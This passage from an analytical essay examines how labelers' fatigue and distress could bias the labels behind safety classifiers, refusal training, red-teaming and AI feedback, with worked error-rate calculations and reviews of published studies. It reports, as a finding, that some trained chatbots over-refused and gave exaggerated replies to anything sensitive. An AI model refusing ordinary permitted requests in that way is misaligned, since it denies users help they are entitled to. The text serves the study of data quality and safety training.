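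Several newer projects leave most of the labeling to models. For the Chinese-language data in *CHILLGuard* (2026), four language models vote on whether each item is safe. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one model labels and a more capable one checks the result. This allows much larger datasets. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training samples for the first Llama Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. However, the relabeled dataset in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) still relied on human adjudication.

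Strain among labelers probably matters less for bulk training data now than it did when Sama workers labeled violent text for OpenAI. It may matter more for the small sets of expert labels that developers use to reward, tune or test a model, because each label has more effect on the result.

### What constant error rates do

Take a group of items that look alike to a classifier, and let η be the share of them that truly break the policy. Suppose labelers miss 30% of harmful items and raise false alarms on 5% of acceptable ones, whatever the item looks like. The share of the group with a harmful label is then:

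0.70η + 0.05(1 − η) = 0.65η + 0.05

A classifier with enough of these labels will learn this share instead of η. If it flags everything above 0.5, it flags an item only when:

0.65η + 0.05 > 0.5, so η > 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69

It therefore passes content with a 60% chance of breaking the policy, which it would have flagged if the labels had been correct.

If labelers' miss rate m and false-alarm rate f add up to less than 1, the classifier flags an item only when η, the probability that the item is harmful, is above (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f). This cutoff stays at 0.5 when the two rates are equal, even if both are 20%, but moves when they differ. In the earlier table of invented labelers, the one who was less able to tell harmful from acceptable items made both errors 24% of the time, which would leave the cutoff at 0.5. The one who was more reluctant to flag missed 31% of harmful items and raised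 false alarms on 7% of acceptable ones, which would raise the cutoff to about 0.69. Evidence from breast screening and the laboratory suggests that the most likely change is a rise in criterion, meaning greater reluctance to flag, and this would bias a classifier toward passing harmful content.

Constant errors have a simple remedy because an item with a higher η still gets a higher score. A company that knows both error rates can lower its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.375, which is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.05, and flag the same items. It doesn't need the rates if it sets the cutoff so that the classifier flags a chosen share of items. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, choosing thresholds at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. With constant labeling errors, the same conversations would still score highest.

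### Errors that fall in one place

Labelers usually miss some items more often than others. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes noise whose rate depends only on the true class, as in the calculation above, from noise that depends on the item itself, and explains that guarantees about what a model can learn can differ between them. Strain would probably cause item-dependent noise, since numbness should mainly affect how labelers judge borderline items.

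The table shows how this affects a classifier, again with a 5% false alarm rate on acceptable items. If two-thirds of harmful items are borderline, the miss rate across blatant and borderline items averages 30%.

| What labelers miss | Chance of harm needed at a cutoff of 0.5 | At a cutoff of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of all harmful items | 69% | 50% |
| 2% of blatant items | 48% | 35% |
| 44% of borderline items | 88% | 64% |
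| 60% of one category | Never flagged | 93% |

Lowering the cutoff to 0.375 no longer solves the problem, because it makes the classifier too strict with blatant material and leaves it too lenient with borderline material.

The last row is the most worrying because even items that certainly break the policy are labeled harmful only 40% of the time. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would let the whole category through. This might not show up in the overall figures. If self-harm makes up 5% of harmful items, labelers who miss 60% of it and 10% of the other harmful items will miss only 12.5% overall.

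Errors late in a shift do little damage to a classifier if items arrive in random order. Suppose labelers wrongly mark 5% of harmless items as harmful, and miss 10% of harmful items for most of the shift and 30% in the last quarter. They miss 15% on average. A classifier trained on their labels, with a cutoff of 0.5, will flag an item when its true chance of being harmful is at least 56%, compared with 53% if they had missed 10% throughout. But if a platform keeps violent videos for the end of the day, all the extra misses will be violent videos, and the classifier will flag one only when its chance of being harmful is at least 69%.

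Machines also make errors that cluster. In a pilot for *HaloGuard 1.0*, a model checked whether Amharic translations of harmful prompts had kept their meaning. It rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review and another automated check had found accurate. The developers switched the model's check off for Amharic and some other African languages. Otherwise, the check would have removed nearly all the harmful examples in Amharic, and the classifier might have learned to treat Amharic text as safe.

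### Experiments with wrong labels

An experiment in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) resembles what would happen if all labelers raised their criterion for calling a reply harmful. The researchers' classifier, which checks a chatbot's reply as it appears, was flagging too many harmless replies, so they relabeled 19,033 borderline replies as safe, equal to about 4% of their main training set. The false-alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful replies that the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points. The researchers concluded that it had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

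This result suggests that changing borderline labels in one direction can affect far more than the relabeled items. Many of the new labels may have been correct, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of labeling errors. Lenin and colleagues attribute the effect to a lack of matching harmful examples, and in later rounds they paired every safe reply with a harmful one to the same prompt. If tired labelers marked the harmful replies in such pairs as safe, they would remove the contrast that the classifier needs.

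Markov and colleagues had a model write twice as many examples as they already had, and gave each one the label its prompt called for without checking whether the text fit. Adding this noisy data made the classifier worse. The wrong labels may not be the only reason, since the added text may also have differed in style from real traffic. The same approach might work better today because the models that write the text have improved so much.

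Scattered errors seem less harmful. When Kern and colleagues trained models on labels from their five tweet layouts, the models agreed with each other more than the labels did. Richie, Grover and Tsui used simulations to argue that a model's performance can exceed the level of agreement among its annotators (*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, 2022). In the first row of the table, labelers miss 30% of even the most certain violations, but the classifier catches them all because those items still get a harmful label 70% of the time.

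Simulations that add labeling errors at random can be misleading about the effects of distress and fatigue. Randomly flipping 10% of labels, for example, would be a poor way to study labelers who wrongly mark the same cruel jokes as acceptable every afternoon.

### When voting helps

Collecting several labels per item is the usual protection against individual mistakes. If three labelers each miss 30% of harmful items independently, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them miss the same item:

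3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If labelers make errors independently, a majority vote among three cuts the miss rate from 30% to 21.6%, and a vote among five cuts it to 16.3%. If all three labelers miss exactly the same items, the rate stays at 30% even though the company pays for three labels per item.

Labelers can make the same errors without talking to each other. Suppose half of the harmful items are easy, with a 10% chance that any labeler misses them, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Each labeler misses 30% on average, but a majority of three misses 2.8% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 26.4% overall. Voting therefore helps much less than the standard calculation implies. If each labeler has a 60% chance of missing any item in a category, voting raises the miss rate to 64.8%.

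Shared working conditions, such as labeling a batch at the end of the same shift, could have the same effect. A company could make its votes more reliable, at little extra cost, by collecting an item's three labels at different points in the shift and from people who have been working on different material. The gain may be small, since having the second reader in breast screening review cases in reverse order did not increase cancer detection.

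A jury of language models doesn't get tired, but its members may have learned the same mistakes. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) compared three models' votes on safety labels and found modest similarity scores of 0.30 to 0.40. The sample contained only items on which two models had outvoted the third, so it could not reveal mistakes that all three shared. The study also compared the jury's labels with expert labels, which is a better check.

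### When the test contains the same mistakes

Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and that labelers again missed 30% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable ones. They will have labeled 70 harmful and 45 acceptable items as harmful. A classifier that copies the labelers exactly will score 100%. One that makes no errors will disagree with the labels on 75 items, so it will score 92.5% and seem to miss 45 of the 115 items labeled harmful. A company that relied on these scores would choose the worse classifier.

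Inan and colleagues split their labeled data at random, using three quarters to train Llama Guard and the rest to test it. Any labeling mistakes the red team made consistently would therefore appear in both parts. They also tested the model on two public datasets that other people had labeled, which partly guards against this problem. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites research that puts wrong labels at about 5% in real datasets and notes that test data with wrong labels can greatly overstate a model's accuracy.

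When developers review their classifiers' apparent errors, they find that some come from faulty test labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 such errors and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy. They judged the labels by their own rules, however, and a company that grades its own model has an interest in attributing errors to the test.

Surprisingly, the labeling errors in some datasets seem to be mostly acceptable content marked as harmful. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, most of the harmful prompts that its classifier seemed to miss were acceptable prompts with the wrong label. Similarly, a model that relabeled the training data for *Protect* (2025) changed about 21% of the labels, mostly from harmful to acceptable. Labelers whose threshold for calling content harmful had risen would have made the opposite mistake. This doesn't count strongly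 against an effect of fatigue, because a stricter original policy would also explain the pattern, but it is a good reason not to assume that misses dominate in existing datasets. If labelers missed 5% of harmful content and wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable content, a classifier trained on their labels with a 50% cutoff would flag anything with more than a 31% chance of being harmful.

Many test sets also obscure how much people disagree. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined a model trained on 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people. The model scored 0.973 on the area under the ROC curve, the accuracy measure used in the radiology experiment, when they tested it in the usual way against one combined label per comment. Its score fell to 0.726 when they compared its answers with the label each rater would usually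 give.

To estimate a rater's usual answer, they needed to know how often people give a different one. If someone labels an item twice, and each label has a probability p of differing from the usual answer, the two labels will disagree with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Crowd workers who relabeled disputed texts for Abercrombie and colleagues changed 25.6% of their answers, which implies a chance of about 15% that any one answer was a slip. For toxic comments, Gordon and colleagues estimated an average of 12%. Gordon's team used such estimates to remove answers that were probably slips and kept the rest as real opinions.

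Most of the drop from 0.973 comes from disagreement between people rather than faults in the model, since even an ideal classifier that always sided with the majority would reach only 0.734. Under a written policy, some of the opinions behind that disagreement would be wrong. The method assumes that a person's usual answer stays the same while they work. Someone who is lenient all afternoon would give the same lenient answer twice, and the method would count it as an opinion. Researchers would have to repeat items at different points in the shift to detect that change.

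### Repairing the labels

Relabeling everything is expensive, so developers look for labels that are probably wrong. Markov and colleagues split their training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to predict labels for the other half. They audited some of the labels that differed from the predictions, and if more than 30% of those were wrong, annotators relabeled every item whose label differed from the prediction.

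Checking labels against two models' predictions works well for scattered errors. If labelers miss 30% of blatant violations, both models will still classify such items as harmful, contradicting the wrong labels. But if labelers miss 60% of a category, both models will learn to classify it as safe. Their predictions will then conflict with the 40% of labels that are correct, so the auditors will find few mistakes and nobody will relabel anything. The method in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) may have the same weakness, since it uses a similar split and labels items as "controversial" when the models' predictions conflict. In *DT-Guard* (2026), developers keep every label on which a model and the original source agree, so any mistake they share will remain.

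Auditors also need a random sample of undisputed items, with extra items from rare categories, and they need to be rested when they check it. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) recommends estimating how uncertain each prediction is, then relabeling doubtful examples or declining to decide. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which used language models to direct people to likely errors in logic datasets, advises testing on a small sample whether the models leave correct labels alone. A safety team could run the same test on its gold items.

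Noise correction uses known error rates to adjust the model or its results instead of changing the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image datasets, reverses the formula given earlier to correct for an annotator who accepted 29% of wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. If such an annotator finds errors in 10% of labels, about 14% are actually wrong.

Correcting a classifier for labeling errors requires precise estimates of labelers' error rates, which are hard to get. If labelers miss 30 of 100 harmful gold items (items whose correct labels are known), the true miss rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%, and the classifier's corrected cutoff from 0.42 down to 0.33. A company would need separate estimates for each category, and for blatant and borderline items within each category, which soon requires thousands of gold items.

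Giving less weight to labels from late in a session would probably do little to correct for fatigue. In the earlier example with items in random order, dropping the last quarter of the shift would lower the chance of harm needed only from 56% to 53%, and would lose a quarter of the labels. If all the violent videos come at the end, giving them less weight won't help, because labelers will still have missed 30% of those that remain. New labelers may also be less accurate early in a session, while they are still learning the policy, than late in it. Mixing the queue and taking second labels at another time of day should work better.

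### From a tired labeler to a worse classifier

None of the studies discussed here measured labelers' distress or fatigue and then trained a classifier on their labels. Kern and colleagues came closest by comparing early and late labels, but did not measure how tired the labelers were.

A company could run the missing test with ordinary crowd workers or moderators. Several thousand posts would each get two labels, one from a worker in the first hour of a shift and one from a worker in the last hour. The company would train one classifier on the early labels and another on the late ones, keeping everything else the same, and repeat the training several times because results vary from run to run. It would then test both classifiers on the same set of posts, labeled by rested experts and including many borderline posts from each category.

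To separate distress from fatigue, the company could again randomly assign labelers to violent videos or counterfeit listings, this time for the middle of the shift, and ask everyone about their mood and tiredness before each batch. If the late labels were measurably worse but the two classifiers performed equally well, the company would have more reason to worry about its labelers than about its model.

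## How labeling errors carry over into refusal training

A chatbot learns what to refuse partly from people who write answers for it, compare its answers or rate them for harm. Training can teach the chatbot to help with dangerous requests if these people overlook harm, or to turn away ordinary users if they see harm where there is none. The studies below measured how often these people disagree and how many of their labels look wrong. None compared labels from rested and strained workers, so the studies give direct evidence of errors in refusal data but not of what caused them.

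### One question about painkillers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many painkillers are too many. The user may have a bad headache or be thinking about suicide. The developer's policy is to give the daily limit printed on the packet, explain where to get urgent help and leave out the lethal dose. A labeler's judgment of this request can affect the chatbot in four ways.

| What the labeler does | Result of a miss | Result of a false alarm |
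|---|---|---|
| Writes an answer for the chatbot to imitate | The answer includes a fatal dose | The answer is a bare refusal |
| Compares two answers | The fatal-dose answer beats a refusal | A refusal beats the good answer |
| Rates answers so that the developer can remove harmful ones | The fatal-dose answer stays in the training data | The good answer disappears and refusals remain |
| Checks a model that grades answers | The grader learns to accept fatal doses | The grader learns to penalize good answers |

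For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce written answers, called demonstrations, and comparisons. A contractor who wants to save effort can write a one-sentence refusal instead of a careful answer that takes several sentences. But here too, the policy determines what counts as an error. In the training data, helpfulness took priority when a user asked for something potentially harmful, so a contractor who answered a risky question may have been following instructions.

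Comparisons train a preference model, which gives each answer a score r. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic, another AI company, did this. The scores predict how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Training then rewards the chatbot for high-scoring answers to many prompts. If 80% of labelers prefer the good painkiller answer to a bare refusal, the good answer should score about 1.39 higher. If 30% of all choices are then randomly recorded backwards, the share falls to 62% and the gap to 0.49, but training still favors the good answer. If labelers instead become so wary of the topic that only 45% choose the good answer, the gap is −0.20 and training favors the refusal.

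Comparisons offer some protection against a rise in the criterion, the change that the laboratory and screening evidence makes most likely. A labeler who needs more evidence before calling anything harmful can still tell which of two answers is worse. In the equal-variance model, a labeler who judges only harm chooses correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), which does not depend on the criterion. This probability is 92% for a d′ of 2 and 84% for a d′ of 1.4. The protection weakens if the labeler has to choose the better answer overall, because a labeler with a dulled sense of harm gives more weight to helpfulness and may choose the fatal-dose answer for being so informative.

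Harm ratings have no such protection. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from Peking University, workers checked each question and answer against 14 harm categories and marked the pair safe only if it was harmless in all of them. They then ranked the answers to each question and had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. Wrongly marking the good painkiller answer unsafe could therefore push it below a bare refusal, even though, when ranking, workers were told to prefer answers with useful guidance. Workers could report safety labels that looked wrong, and the researchers rechecked them.

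Checking fourteen categories also makes false alarms more likely. If a worker wrongly sees harm 1% of the time in each category, and these errors are independent, they will mark about 13% of harmless pairs unsafe.

### Over-refusal from correct labels

For Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, crowd workers tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behavior. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "harmful" meant, and they checked the quality of workers' writing instead of their choices. When the researchers later compared about 320 of those choices with their own, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

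Agreement this low could have many causes besides strain. The workers had no detailed policy to apply, and two replies to the same message may be almost equally bad. The task also confused people. In early versions, workers sometimes had to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply, and Bai and colleagues noticed that this led to mistakes.

At one stage, about 20 workers supplied around 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. Only one worker made each choice during a conversation, so nobody could outvote a prolific worker who had become numb or careless.

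Some of the resulting chatbots refused too much and gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a bare refusal is easy to learn and gets a very good harmlessness score. Because workers had picked the worse reply each time, the data also gave little information about what makes a very good reply to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. False alarms by workers were thus probably not the main reason for the excessive refusals, and a chatbot could refuse the painkiller question even if every worker had compared the answers correctly.

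### Agreement, and a small survey of mood

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowd workers to get Anthropic's models to say something harmful. Each worker rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three other people rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.32 on the full scale with the attacker's own rating included. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers left out the attacker's rating and reduced the scale to success or failure. Some of the disagreement may reflect missing expertise, since few crowd workers can tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

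The researchers took unusual care over workers' well-being. They warned people about the content, let attackers avoid any topic and let reviewers skip a conversation after previewing it. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour and had no quota. In an optional survey, they rated how the reviewing had made them feel, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for both "ashamed" and "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive".

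These numbers suggest that short, well-paid and voluntary review of text doesn't have to distress most people. But they come from only 49 responses by 15 reviewers. An average of 0.31 could mean that 15 responses were slightly above zero or that four were near the top of the scale. The survey did not cover the Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote most of the attacks. The responses were also de-identified, so it would be hard to check whether upset reviewers gave different ratings.

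BeaverTails workers had much longer hours. About 70 full-time workers labeled for eight hours a day on weekdays, and 55% of the pairs in the larger version of the dataset were unsafe. Workers agreed on 82% of safety labels and 61% of harmlessness rankings. Chance would produce about 51% agreement on the safety labels, so 82% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63.

The workers' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. During the first two weeks, the researchers had rejected every batch. Ji and colleagues attribute much of this rise to splitting the task into a safety label and a later ranking. If the workers did become tired or numb over those months, better instructions more than offset the effect on overall agreement. But we cannot tell from the overall figures whether accuracy fell each afternoon. The researchers rechecked at least 10% of each batch, so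 they could check for this if the system had recorded when each worker gave each label.

### An audit of harmlessness data

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) searched for wrong labels in 11 datasets that developers can use to make models harmless. Seven came from one collection of online comments. The other four came from Anthropic's two collections of conversations, BeaverTails and a related Peking University dataset.

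The method assumes that texts with similar meanings should have the same label. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that a program can find its nearest neighbors. The program estimates how often each kind of label is wrong from how often neighboring labels agree. It then flags the texts whose labels agree least with those of their neighbors.

The program flagged an average of 6.16% of labels as wrong, with a range from 2.2% to 15.1%. In one apparent error, from BeaverTails, a user asked how to hack Amazon for free books, and the reply that this could not be done legally was labeled "unsafe". This false alarm would discourage a refusal, so false alarms teach over-refusal only when the mislabeled reply is a helpful answer.

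The two highest estimates, 15.1% and 12.4%, were for Anthropic's data, and much of the apparent error seems to come from how Zhu and colleagues converted it. The workers had only said which of two conversations was more harmful. Zhu and colleagues labeled one conversation in each pair harmful and the other harmless, although both might be harmful or both harmless. They also split longer conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole, so a polite opening could be labeled harmful. Without these two datasets, the average estimate falls to about 4.5%.

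Human checks suggest that the program raised many false alarms and missed most of the errors. In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments from the toxicity dataset. They found wrong labels on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones. Because the program had flagged only 4.8% of the dataset, those rates imply that the annotators would dispute about 20% of all labels, and that the program would find only a tenth of these. However, the annotators may have used a different standard from the original raters. The dataset counted a comment as toxic if 30% of raters did.

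Cleaning the labels still helped. When Zhu and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2, another early language model, to detect toxic comments, both did better on the human-checked sample after cleaning. BERT's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic comments caught, rose from 47% to 54%. The gains on conversations were often small. For example, BERT's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.1% on BeaverTails items whose original and cleaned labels agreed. All of these models were classifiers, and nobody trained a chatbot on the cleaned labels and counted its refusals, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

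An error rate doesn't show why the errors happened. A worker who marks a fatal-dose answer as safe may be exhausted, may not know the dose is fatal, or may have clicked the wrong button, and the dataset records the same label each time. The audit could also miss errors caused by strain. If tired workers mark all the answers of one kind as safe, the labels on neighboring answers will agree, and the program will be unlikely to flag any of them.

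### Attacks that nobody tries

Red-teamers also affect refusal training, because their attacks supply many of the requests that the model learns to refuse. If a red-teamer avoids a subject, the result is missing examples rather than wrong labels, so auditing the labels won't reveal the problem.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labor" because red-teamers have to act out harmful roles and help create the material that upsets them. A red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist for hours. The paper cites interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. It also cites an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress while giving shocks to a learner they knew was virtual. That result makes it plausible that attacking a chatbot can be distressing even though no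 one gets hurt.

Distress could narrow the range of attacks that red-teamers try. Some might avoid child abuse or suicide, or abandon a conversation just as it starts to work. An exhausted red-teamer might keep reusing a trick that worked earlier in the day. The interviews also suggest that people felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job, so the most inventive attackers might be the first to hold back or leave. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which lasting, uncontrollable stress limited creativity, but they leave the effect on red-teaming to future studies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological impact of the work.

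Ganguli and colleagues' data contain gaps like these, but there are other explanations for them. In the reviewed sample, attacks about self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common than attacks about discrimination or violence. Workers were free to avoid upsetting topics, but they may also have found insults easier to think of. Some workers filled in a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. The researchers linked this to pay, since workers on Mechanical Turk earned more by finishing more tasks. The dataset also has no attacks that ask for harmful computer code, perhaps because few workers thought of asking for it or knew how to.

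Employers can also limit which risks red-teamers look for. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. The paper describes organizational resistance and inertia as obstacles, and reports that some subtle risks to vulnerable users came to light only after release. Even a well-rested red-teamer will miss those risks if nobody asks about vulnerable users.

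To test the effect of strain, a company could randomly assign red-teamers to spend an hour acting out either violent abuse or credit card fraud. Everyone would then attack the same model on a new subject, such as dangerous medical advice. Reviewers who didn't know which group each person was in would count how many different strategies that person tried and how many worked. Counting only successful attacks would be misleading, because one template can succeed fifty times.

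### What AI feedback takes over

Several methods now let models make judgments that crowd workers used to make. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model also compares pairs of answers for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and the prompts included attacks written by crowd workers, so any gaps in those attacks could carry over into training.

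With rule-based rewards, a model checks each answer against short statements about, for example, whether it refuses or lectures the user, and the results become part of the reward. Ji and colleagues mention that OpenAI used an early form of this method for GPT-4. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, the chatbot learns the text of the safety policy and reasons about it before answering. Another model with access to the policy grades the answers, so people don't have to write or label each one.

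These methods should remove most of the fatigue from routine labeling. A model applies the same rule to the painkiller question at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, and people see far fewer disturbing answers. Some evidence also suggests that a model can judge better than a single crowd worker. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed 900 chatbot answers, with about five people per answer. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the average human score (0.58, where 1 is perfect) than individual workers did with the average of the others (0.32). When the researchers looked at disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3 and thought the workers might have lacked knowledge or time. The study was about whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, so it is only indirect evidence about grading refusals.

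AI feedback does not remove the problem altogether, because people still write the rules. If a rule forbids any information that could help someone harm themselves, the grader may penalize every good answer to the painkiller question. A grader following a bad rule repeats the mistake in every case, while a tired labeler makes it only some of the time. But the people who write the rules can work slowly, ask colleagues and correct a rule later without relabeling anything.

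People also label the small sets of answers that developers use to calibrate a grader. A distressed expert might mark 12 of 30 good answers to questions about medicines as unsafe. A grader that correctly accepts all 30 would then match 18 of the labels, while one that rejects those 12 and three others would match 27. The developer would probably choose the second grader, which may then reject half of the good answers throughout training. A second expert could check the labels by labeling the same 30 answers on another day, which would take perhaps an hour.

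Audits and manual red-teaming also bring people back into the process. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists manual red-teaming studies from as recently as 2026, including the tests of the constitutional classifiers described earlier, whose training data came largely from a model. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support red-teamers instead of replacing them, partly so that people can keep developing the skill.

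If models label the easy cases, people will get the ambiguous ones, where strain is most likely to change a label, so the work may be harder on each person. Pendse and colleagues also expect red-teamers to get stranger and more disturbing material that automated attacks do not cover. Developers could give each expert short blocks of ambiguous or disturbing cases with ordinary work in between, which would add little cost compared with labeling several hundred thousand answers by hand.
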